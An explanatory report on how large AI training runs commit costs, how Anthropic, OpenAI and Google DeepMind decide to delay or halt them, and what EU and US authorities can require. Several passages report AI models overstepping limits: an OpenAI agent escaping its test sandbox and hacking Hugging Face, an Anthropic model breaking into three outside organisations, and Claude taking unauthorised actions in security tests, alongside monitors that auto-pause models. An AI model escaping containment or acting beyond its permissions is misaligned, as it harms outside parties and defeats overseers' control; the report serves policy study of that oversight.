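# Approving, continuing or halting large AI training runs before and after the money is committed

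## What a large training run is and when its costs are committed

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Tens of thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the data well. The developer can then copy, test, use, sell or delete the model. Chips and the electricity to run them are scarce, so developers contract for both long before a run starts, and much of the money is committed before the model exists.

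The size of a training run is usually measured by its compute. Here, compute mostly means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), though the word can also mean the hardware. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's rating in FLOP per second is the car's speed. Performing 10^26 FLOP would take about three months on 50,000 Nvidia H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed.

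### The stages of a run, followed through one example

Suppose a developer plans a run that will cost $810 million. The figures are invented, but the order of events is typical. At any date, the $810 million divides into sunk cost (money the developer has spent and cannot recover), owed cost (money it has not yet paid but must pay whether or not the run goes ahead) and avoidable cost (money it will spend only if the run goes ahead).

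The developer starts with small experiments. From January 2027 it spends $5 million a month for a year training small models to learn which designs and data mixtures work. It uses the results to fit scaling laws, which are fairly regular relations between compute and prediction error, and then uses these laws to forecast how the large model will perform. By 1 March it has spent $10 million that it can't recover, but it owes nothing and could still avoid spending the other $800 million.

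The next day it reserves hardware and power. The contract gives it a cluster from April to September 2028 for $600 million, which at $2 per chip-hour is about 68,000 chips. It pays $60 million on signing and $90 million in each of the six months, whether or not it uses the machines (a take-or-pay contract). Signing thirteen months ahead is normal. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Waiting is expensive. Citing the company's amended filing, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that compute on short-term commitments currently costs Anthropic "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year ones. To get the lower rate, a company gives up the freedom to change its mind.

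Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, runs from April to July 2028. The developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. It can test these or resume training from them, so a pause need not destroy the work. Each month $90 million moves from owed to sunk. Another $20 million, for staff and data that only this run needs, moves from avoidable to sunk.

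Further training continues through August and September at the same monthly cost. The developer trains the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this work as using far less compute than pretraining. That was a fair description of models up to about 2024 but may not hold for newer ones.

Testing for dangerous abilities and other faults follows in October and costs $10 million. In November the developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors, so this internal use can matter a good deal before any customer sees the model. The developer releases the model in December and spends $20 million on the launch. Later spending on answering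 users' requests is a cost of the product, not of the run.

| Date | What comes next | Sunk ($m) | Owed ($m) | Avoidable ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Signing the contract | 10 | 0 | 800 |
| 3 March 2027 | More experiments | 70 | 540 | 200 |
| 1 April 2028 | Pretraining | 120 | 540 | 150 |
| 1 June 2028 | Second half of pretraining | 340 | 360 | 110 |
| 1 August 2028 | Further training | 560 | 180 | 70 |
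| 1 October 2028 | Testing | 780 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 November 2028 | Internal use, then release | 790 | 0 | 20 |

Avoidable cost falls most when someone signs a contract, from $800 million to $200 million within two days. A board that meets on 1 April 2028 to decide whether to begin pretraining, the run in the narrow sense, can still avoid only $150 million of the $810 million.

Halting in April would not necessarily waste the $540 million still owed, because the developer would still have the cluster. Its reuse value is whatever it is worth in its best other use. Large clusters do switch between jobs. SpaceX's share-offering documents, quoted in Willison (2026), describe the company training its Grok 5 model at its COLOSSUS II site while renting out capacity across that site and its older neighbour to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and has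 had more customer demand than it could serve. A halted run would probably leave few chips idle for long in a market like that of 2026, but it might leave many idle in a glut.

### What a run costs, and what the money buys

Outsiders usually estimate the price of a run from its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

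$$\text{Cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H800 chips, whose peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu treat utilization of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 as plausible for pretraining, which puts the same run between $120 million and $560 million. They assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, so each FLOP costs more. Any single published cost figure for a run should have error bars about this wide.

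*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the standard historical study, estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million. It found that such costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Growth since GPT-4 looks somewhat slower, closer to a doubling each year. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's later estimates and finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates cover only models whose compute outsiders can work out, so the most expensive run may have cost more.

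The $40 million is also an amortized figure, which approximates what the run used up. Cottier and colleagues counted only the value that GPT-4's hardware lost during the run, assuming that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. Buying the hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million, twenty times as much. That is closer to what somebody had to put at risk before the run could happen.

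The same study found that computing hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, counting their shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. Up-front costs also dominate in newer figures for whole data centers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread evenly over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost. A developer that owns its machines therefore saves very little by switching them off, because it committed to almost all of the avoidable cost when it bought them.

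### One run is a small part of a company's computing

Company-wide totals are far larger than any of these figures and easy to confuse with them. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of this money pays for serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

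Even within research spending, the final runs take the smaller part. Denain and Wu estimate that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text written by models) and models the companies never released. Three companies is a small sample. The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the computation is probably higher.

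Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller gap, with total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Much of the difference may arise because they count the work that leads to one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers do. Much of that broader work would go ahead whatever happened to a particular run, so it doesn't belong in the run's cost when someone is deciding whether to halt the run.

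Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Most of that money is owed in the sense of the table above, but it is for a general supply of computing over many years, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it depends on any one model.

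### Why laws count compute

The EU's AI Act and several American measures have used a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives mostly practical reasons for using one. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and training a leading model requires a great deal of it. A developer can estimate the amount before training, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also avoids burdening universities and small firms. The article recommends using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to measure how dangerous they are.

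Deciding what to count is difficult. Estimates often cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's law adds up everything meant to improve the model before deployment. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting the whole project, including discarded branches, because developers could otherwise shift work into exempt categories. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of the stronger model whose outputs helped train it. They also propose separate thresholds for dollars and FLOP, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other.

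Their broad count suits a law that has to resist gaming, but it is a rather poor basis for deciding whether to halt a run, because it includes finished work and money already spent.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models will come to include fairly ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better methods let capable models stay below it. The startup Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, at predicting text, using about a fiftieth of the compute and spending around $0.5 million.

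### Approval to train and approval to release

Permission to start a run and permission to release its result are separate decisions, and whoever makes them has different things to go on.

The model doesn't exist yet when training is approved, so the reviewer has to rely on the planned compute, small experiments and a forecast from scaling laws. These predict the model's average error rather well and its particular abilities much less well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. They may well be right, but that doesn't help the reviewer much, because completing a working cyberattack is also all-or-nothing.

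Someone approving release can test the finished model, which gives much better evidence than a forecast, but by then the developer in the example has spent all but $20 million. Refusing release keeps the model from the public, but it can't undo whatever the model did for the developer's own staff in November, and it leaves a file on the developer's servers that someone could steal. Refusing approval to train can prevent those harms as well, but that decision has to rest on a forecast. Checkpoints allow a decision in between, because a reviewer can test the half-trained model in June, when the developer can still avoid spending $110 million and the cluster has four months left to run.

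## How AI companies decide whether to start, delay or stop a run

A company that could stop a run at several points still needs a reason to stop and someone with the authority to do it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are published safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions the company will take if one does. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

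Under all three frameworks, a run's size or price is not a reason to delay it. The triggers are the model's abilities, which a company mostly discovers after training the model at least partway. The frameworks therefore suit decisions late in a run better than the decision to start one.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds concern help with chemical or biological weapons, and the third concerns AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth covers AI systems that automate research, and it matters most for training because all of Anthropic's firm commitments to delay development depend on it.

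Anthropic will treat the research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also treat it as met if AI progress runs at double the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the difference. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the pace means fitting two years of gains into one. Suppose a normal year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double pace would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

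The main evidence is the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which covers its publicly released models and any internal models that add significantly to the risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. All of this evidence concerns models that already exist. The report describes a review before staff start using a new model, but in the earlier example that review falls in November 2028, seven months after pretraining begins.

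The 2026 version of the policy ties reviews to the calendar and to decisions to deploy, with no fixed review point before pretraining. The 2024 version came closer to having one. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements, so a large enough run could trigger an assessment by itself.

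At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what development may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. The Trust can also demand an outside review, but under the policy neither the Trust nor the reviewers can veto a run. A board can still overrule a chief executive under its ordinary powers.

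The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic gives a deployment partnership as an example, but a computing contract would be a more useful one, because signing it commits the company to large costs it could otherwise have avoided.

Training itself can be stopped under the policy, but the commitment to stop depends on what competitors are doing:

| Situation, once Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold | Commitment |
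|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has such a model or soon will, and its precautions look weak or unclear | No commitment to delay |

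Anthropic doesn't spell out the last row, which covers whatever the other two rows don't. This is probably the usual case while several companies stay within months of each other. Anthropic does promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it stresses in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though outsiders can't hold it to that as a commitment.

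Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that the rewritten policy dropped the commitment to pause without lowering any of the protections already in use. Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays complaints about the change from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

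I would be a mistake to dismiss Anthropic's argument, since a lone pause could well hand the lead to somebody worse.

 It does mean, though, that the policy binds Anthropic least when the race is closest.

### Meeting a threshold without stopping

The research threshold had its first real test in November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November the company amended its prospectus to warn that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, notes that in the same filing the company admits to a past acceleration that it noticed only afterwards, and warns that it may rewrite the policy.

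Three days later, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) after spending weeks inside Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and reads the evidence as showing that "dramatic acceleration" had already arrived.

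On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document covers a single model while the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

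Using a forecast makes sense if the company tends to notice accelerations late. But declaring the threshold met did not require Anthropic to stop training. According to the table above, it would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or if its competitors had all shown strong precautions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has a firmer rule about training, at least in the version it published in April 2025. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. The first version, from December 2023, similarly allowed further development only of models whose risk, after precautions, was high or lower. A group of staff advises, the chief executive or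 a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework puts more weight on deployment. Its first version, from May 2024, provided for pausing deployment or development if a model set off early-warning tests before protections were ready, though it also allowed the company to respond with extra precautions. The September 2025 version requires a review of the safety case before an outside launch and, for some AI research abilities, before large-scale use inside the company. Google committees give the approval. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

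OpenAI stopped some training in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the decision to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI cited a security incident during testing that involved the AI company Hugging Face, and early findings that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather the evidence OpenAI wanted before resuming the large one.

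OpenAI acted on a preliminary finding, before it had established that Astra was at the Critical level. Such a rule probably has to work this way, because a company that waits for certainty will have finished the training by then. OpenAI wrote in a post, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow with the models' abilities.

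The company also introduced a much faster way to stop a model. Fortune (2026) reports that new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. These tools can interrupt a dangerous episode before executives meet, but a person still has to decide whether the larger run should resume.

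### Anthropic's postponement of pretraining

Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

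The postponement that became public in the autumn was different because it came before a large run had begun. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the delay as one of several steps to slow down, though he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

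Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend). Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Amodei denied that an incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision.

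The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur describes a fairly concrete programme of work:

- Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments.
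- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own.
- It is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, and will assess whether major new methods are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

Much of this is easier to do before pretraining than during it. A company can't replace data the model has already learned from without repeating some of the work, and a secure cluster is most useful if the weights have never been anywhere else.

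Anthropic continued other work while it delayed the pretraining run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research had not paused and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Customers kept access to every current model. However, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports this step. Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

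Training in general had not stopped during the autumn either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned about. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about eleven weeks of progress at the older pace, minus whatever the smaller experiments recover.

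The financial cost is harder to estimate because it depends on what Anthropic did with the chips. If the developer in the earlier example had waited six weeks with its cluster already reserved, the wait would have cost it $135 million, minus the value of any other work it ran on the cluster. A company that can use spare capacity to serve customers may lose much less.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei did not name a measurement that would decide this.

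### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and Amodei wants the law to require a much longer one.

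Waiting probably slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. In METR's polls and interviews, staff with Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was roughly double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those estimates are right, 14 days with the older model would produce as much as seven days with the newer one, so each wait would set research back by about a week. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and the true figure could easily be lower.

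Even a delay of a week or two may be useful if testers spend it looking for faults before the new model influences its successor. If the tests take longer, the delay will end before they finish.

### What outsiders could check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the postponement had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, since the company decides which research counts as capabilities research and which counts as safety research.

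Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which disclosed that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. The filing also shows that the decision came at least a month before the essay, but it doesn't establish the original date or give investors any criteria for resuming.

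The share price is also weak evidence. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining major indexes at that day's close, which forces index funds to buy.

In September, Amodei (2026) had proposed an answer to the problem of checking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with "employee-like access", as some banking supervisors do in banks. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to admit independent evaluators too.

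With that kind of access, an evaluator could easily check the plans and computing logs to see when pretraining was due to start, when it began, and which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Judging whether Anthropic was right to be satisfied in January is much harder unless the company writes down its standard beforehand. It apparently did something similar for the engineers it reassigned earlier in the year.

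Evaluators so far appear to have less access than promised. In the November essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi, commenting on that essay, writes that the companies are letting evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches adds that the essay leaves open whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

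METR's 11-week investigation, a separate project, better shows what outsiders can obtain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says METR obtained benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR also received a private version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

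METR reported that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That seems a fair reason to keep some technical details secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a start date or the test for resuming a run.

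### OpenAI's halt of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already trained the model, whereas Anthropic postponed training.

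Because the model was already trained, OpenAI could study it but could no longer save the cost of training. Halting the rollout could still be the right decision, because the harm from releasing a model does not depend on what it cost to train. KTVU's brief account mentions only the rollout, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also restricted its own staff's use of the model.

A company that halts late mainly delays its sales and loses ground to competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches.

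## What governments can block today

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run, and none clearly empowers an authority to stop one. Governments can demand information about a run, and they can keep the finished model from some or all of its users. The table shows how each power would apply to the $810 million example run if today's rules were still in force. In that example, the developer signs its computing contract on 2 March 2027, starts pretraining in April 2028 and releases the model that December. The table also includes one American order that the government has since revoked.

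| Power | When it applies in the example | What the authority can order | Sunk ($m) | Avoidable ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, revoked) | From the planning stage | Reports only | 10 at the earliest | 800 |
| Notification duty (EU) | Mid-March 2027, or late April 2028 on a looser reading | Information about the model | 70 or about 200 | 200 or about 135 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | Nothing, because developers take part voluntarily | 790 | 20 |
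| California's SB 53 | Mostly at release | Reports and fines | 790 | 20 |
| Filing rules (China) | Before a public launch | No launch without approval | 790 | 20 |
| Enforcement powers (EU) | From release, possibly from internal use | Access to the model, limits on sale, fines | 790 to 810 | 0 to 20 |
| Export controls (US), as used in June 2026 | Three days after release | A licence for every foreign user | 810 | 0 |

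An authority that hears of a run while most of its cost is still avoidable can do little except read about it.

### Early notice in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could do large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.

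According to the explanatory text that accompanies the Act, the clock starts so early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources up front, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the passage). Lawmakers based a reporting deadline on this early commitment, which also makes a late halt expensive.

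How early the notice arrives depends on when a developer "knows" that its training run will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the example's 68,000 chips are H800s running at a quarter of their peak speed, four months of pretraining comes to about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 18 times the threshold. A developer that books such a cluster almost certainly knows it will cross the threshold, so on a strict reading it should notify by 16 March 2027, when it can still avoid $200 million in costs. But it could argue that it had not yet decided what to train and might split the cluster among several smaller models. On the loosest reading, it knows only when the run crosses the threshold, about a week into April 2028, and has until about 22 April to notify. The recital favours early notice but says only that it should come before training is complete.

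Whichever date applies, the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to reply to its notification. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider. These decisions determine which duties apply to the model, and training can continue throughout.

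The notice still lets the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prepare for a release and talk to the developer beforehand. The recital singles out models whose developers plan to release them openly, because the Office will find it harder to enforce the rules once other people have downloaded the models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Agence Europe that developers would have to comply from that month with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The Commission can also evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever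 is higher. For a company with annual sales of $27 billion, 3 percent is $810 million, which equals the cost of the whole example run.

Those powers give regulators serious control over a product, but they can influence a training run only by threatening the developer's sales. A developer that loses the EU market can keep training and sell the model elsewhere. The threat may be enough if Europe accounts for a large share of expected sales, and a sensible developer would weigh it before signing the contract for the cluster. By December 2028 the money has been spent, and a ban on EU sales would only reduce the developer's return on it.

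### The dispute over the research exemption

There is now a dispute over whether the Commission can act on anything that happens before a model's release. The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service, as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On a plain reading, that exempts pretraining, further training and most of the testing in October 2028.

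Two incidents in the summer of 2026 challenged that reading. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Some lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers such testing.

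MLex (2026), a legal news service, points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which leaves open what happens when a model in a supposedly sealed test affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to clarify its view as soon as possible. An unnamed Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* has since said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

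People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, 4 December). The Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though it might wait until January. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

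Apollo Research argues that the Act applies earlier, once a developer deploys a system, even if only to its own staff. On this reading, the Act would cover the example developer from November 2028 instead of December. The earlier date might prevent some harm inside the company, but it would save almost none of the training cost.

None of these readings gives the Commission the power to stop pretraining. The official's position comes closest, because an escape could happen during training, and the Commission could then perhaps demand better containment as a condition of selling in Europe. A court may well have to decide whether even that is lawful. Apart from the duty to notify, the Commission has no power over a run that stays contained until somebody starts using the model.

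### American orders on reporting and review

In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their security measures and safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Officials could not use the order to refuse a run. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

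The Commerce Department never finished the regulation that would have made the reporting routine. Its September 2024 proposal called for quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. Under that schedule, the example developer would first have reported its run in about October 2027, seven months after signing for the cluster, when only $165 million of the spending could still be avoided. A government that wants to learn of a run before the developer makes the large commitment has to ask about contracts, or about runs planned more than six months ahead.

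President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the release of models. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can ask about a model still under development, so they could talk to the government during training. But the order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models.

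The Congressional Research Service identified gaps in this arrangement. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could prove narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also left "covered frontier model" undefined.

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and limits how a company's own employees can use a new model during the 30 days. If that second-hand account is right, the review also covers internal use, which would make it more useful against risks that arise before release, though it would still come after training.

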